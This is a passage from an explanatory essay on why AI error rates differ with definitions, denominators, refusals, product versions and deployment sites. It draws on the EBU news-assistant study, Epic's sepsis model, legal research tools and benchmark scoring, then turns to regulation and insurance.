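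News questions show how much depends on severity. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, which worked with the BBC on the study.) The same answers have four different error rates:

| What counts as an error | Share of answers |
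|---|---|
| A major inaccuracy, such as an invented detail | 20% |
| A serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Any significant issue | 45% |
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |

The first three figures also appear in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, and the last in a report by ASIS International. The 20% is more relevant to a reader who only wants to know what happened, and the 31% to a newspaper worried that an assistant will attribute false claims to it. The averages also hide a large difference between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, so if each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

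#### Three definitions of sepsis

The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, introduced it in 2018. The usual measure for such a model is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

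*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

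Yet one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise, while his team used clinical criteria.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version of the model that Epic released in 2022, varying only the definition of sepsis. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

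### Refusals and other denominators

A tool that declines a question hasn't given a wrong answer, so refusals lower its error rate per question. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), the published version of the legal study, reports how often each tool gave an accurate answer and how often it gave an incomplete one. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct statement without the citations a lawyer needs. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and may be off by a few points because of rounding.

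| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of all questions | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

About half of the complete answers from Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, are wrong, even though its error rate per question is almost as low as that of Lexis+ AI. A lawyer deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the error rate among complete answers, shown in the last column. Refusals determine how often the lawyer has to fall back on ordinary research.

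The same problem affects the newer sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, and set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the visits they analyzed involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. Here are some error rates for that one model at that one threshold:

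| Denominator | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Patients without an alert | 2% |
| All visits | 18% |
| Patients with sepsis | 40% |
| Patients with an alert | 87% |
| Single scores above the threshold, for sepsis within four hours | 98% |

The 18% error rate is a poor guide to the model's usefulness, because a model that never raised an alert would be wrong on only 4.1% of visits. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know that 87% of alerts are false. Even that rate could be acceptable if checking a patient is quick. If a correct alert gains 10 and a false one loses 1, following alerts breaks even when 10/11, or 91%, of them are false, so these alerts are still worth following.

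None of these rates includes patients for whom the model had no reliable score. The model needs a blood count during the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the result was available. Wong and colleagues left these cases out on the developer's advice. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of sepsis cases caught from 60% to 42%.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

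Developers usually test language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model makes things up. In the first stage of training, it learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

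Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But a typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave some.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives the first model 60 points and the second 70. A buyer who relies on this score would choose the model that answered 30% of the questions wrong over the one that made no errors.

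Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains points on average by answering only if its probability of being right is above t. At t = 90% the penalty is 9 points, so the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70 − 270 = −200. The ratio is the same for the invoice firm, which loses 90 minutes from a wrong reading and gains 10 from a right one.

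This is a strong argument about incentives, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations the scoring causes. It is also relevant to the legal tools, because retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a model scored only as right or wrong still does best by guessing.

### Other versions and other sites

Even a well-defined error rate may describe a product that is no longer on sale. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after Magesh and colleagues had finished testing the first. According to ASIS International, the share of the news assistants' answers about BBC news that had significant issues fell within months, from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study.

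LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the legal study because it predates both companies' current products. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases, but some of its quotations were false and some of its legal arguments were misleading. The court held the lawyer responsible for failing to check them. One brief isn't enough to estimate CoCounsel's error rate, but it shows that the kind of error Magesh and colleagues described still occurs.

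Performance can also vary between sites that use the same version. In the 2026 sepsis study, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. The share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26%. The model did worst at the two academic hospitals, whose patients tended to develop sepsis later in their stay. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more false alarms, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

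The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. About a third of the questions in the legal study concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 11% contained a deliberately false premise. A law firm might see an error rate lower than 17% if it mostly asks routine questions, or higher if it uses the tool only for difficult ones.

### A selected sample

These cases don't show how often makers misstate their error rates. Regulators tend to investigate when a claim looks suspicious, and a product that performs as advertised seldom makes the news. If 50 of 1,000 makers misstated their error rates and regulators brought cases against 20 of them, all 20 public cases would involve a false claim, although only 5% of makers had made one.

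Makers can also influence who measures their products. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times and granted it only after they had published their first results.

Epic's newer sepsis model performed about as well at other sites as Epic had reported. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at four others. These results are much better than the first version's would have suggested, though the first version's results also varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of that version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

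A fair estimate of the average gap between claimed and measured error rates would require a random sample of products, each tested on a random sample of its users' cases. Until someone does that, the documented failures are evidence that large gaps are possible, but they give a buyer little basis for estimating how likely such gaps are.

### What institutions do about the gap

American authorities mostly act after a company has made a doubtful claim. In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detector without competent and reliable evidence.

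Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and had stated the rate accurately.

A hospital would find it very hard to check such a claim. If the rate is per summary, the hospital would need to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident in the claim, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. The result would also depend on what counts as severe. If the rate were instead per sentence, a summary of 20 sentences would have a severe error up to once in 5,000 summaries. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against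 Health Care AI Company* reports that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines its metrics. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims.

Both agreements are in force, but each binds only one company. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is broader. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular metric, so a maker could still choose a denominator that makes its system look more accurate. The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Ordinary invoice-reading software would probably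 not count as high-risk.

#### Monitoring in hospitals

Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them internally, and recommend that each health system test the model on its own patients. The cleanest test is a silent trial, in which the model scores patients but clinicians don't see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one for almost six months, covering every adult patient in nine hospitals.

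Once the alerts are live, they can affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and a false alarm could then count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the four health systems switched to the new model, which suggests that the switch itself had little effect on the records. But all four had already used alerts from the old model, so their earlier records may contain the same distortion.

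#### Insurance

Some insurers exclude AI losses from ordinary liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers sell guarantees of AI performance, as Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has done since 2018.

A guarantee can help a buyer who doesn't know the error rate. Suppose an insurer promises to pay the invoice firm the equivalent of 100 minutes for every error beyond a rate of 5%. Before the premium, following the predictor is then worth 8 minutes per invoice if the error rate is 2% and 5 minutes if it is 30%. An insurer that also gave the two rates even odds would have to charge at least 12.5 minutes per invoice to break even, which is more than the firm could gain. But if the insurer had tested the predictor and was 95% sure of the low rate, it could break even by charging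 1.25 minutes. The firm would then come out ahead at either rate, provided the contract specified what counts as an error and who checks.
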